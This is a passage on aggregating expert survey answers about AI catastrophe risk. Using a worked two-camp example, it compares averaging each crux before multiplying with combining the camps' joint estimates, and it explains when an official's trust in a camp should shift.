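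She should also pool people's answers to each crux separately, then combine the pooled answers into a P(doom). Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, call this the premise-based approach. It lets her give engineers more weight on alignment and political scientists more weight on institutions. Dietrich and List warn that using different weights for different events can produce probabilities that contradict each other. She can avoid this by asking about institutions on the assumption that alignment is hard, because she can then multiply the two pooled answers without contradiction, whatever weights she uses.

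Multiplying can also go wrong if the official averages the camps' estimates for each crux first. Suppose camp A thinks there is an 80% chance that alignment is hard and an 80% chance that institutions fail, while camp B puts each at 20%. Both camps consider the two cruxes unrelated, so A's probability that both happen is 64% and B's is 4%, which average to 34%. If the official averages each crux first, she gets 50% for each, and multiplying those gives only 25%.

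The difference arises because an answer to one question is evidence about which camp to trust. Camp A gave hard alignment four times the probability that camp B did, so if alignment turns out to be hard, the official's trust in A should rise from 50% to 80%. Her probability that institutions fail should then be 68% (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20%). Multiplying this by her 50% probability that alignment is hard gives a 34% probability of both.

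The correction is right only if a camp that understands alignment is also more likely to understand institutions. Otherwise, the official has no reason to shift her trust and should stay with 25%. She can calculate both figures if the survey's organizers release each person's answers to every crux, not just the averages.
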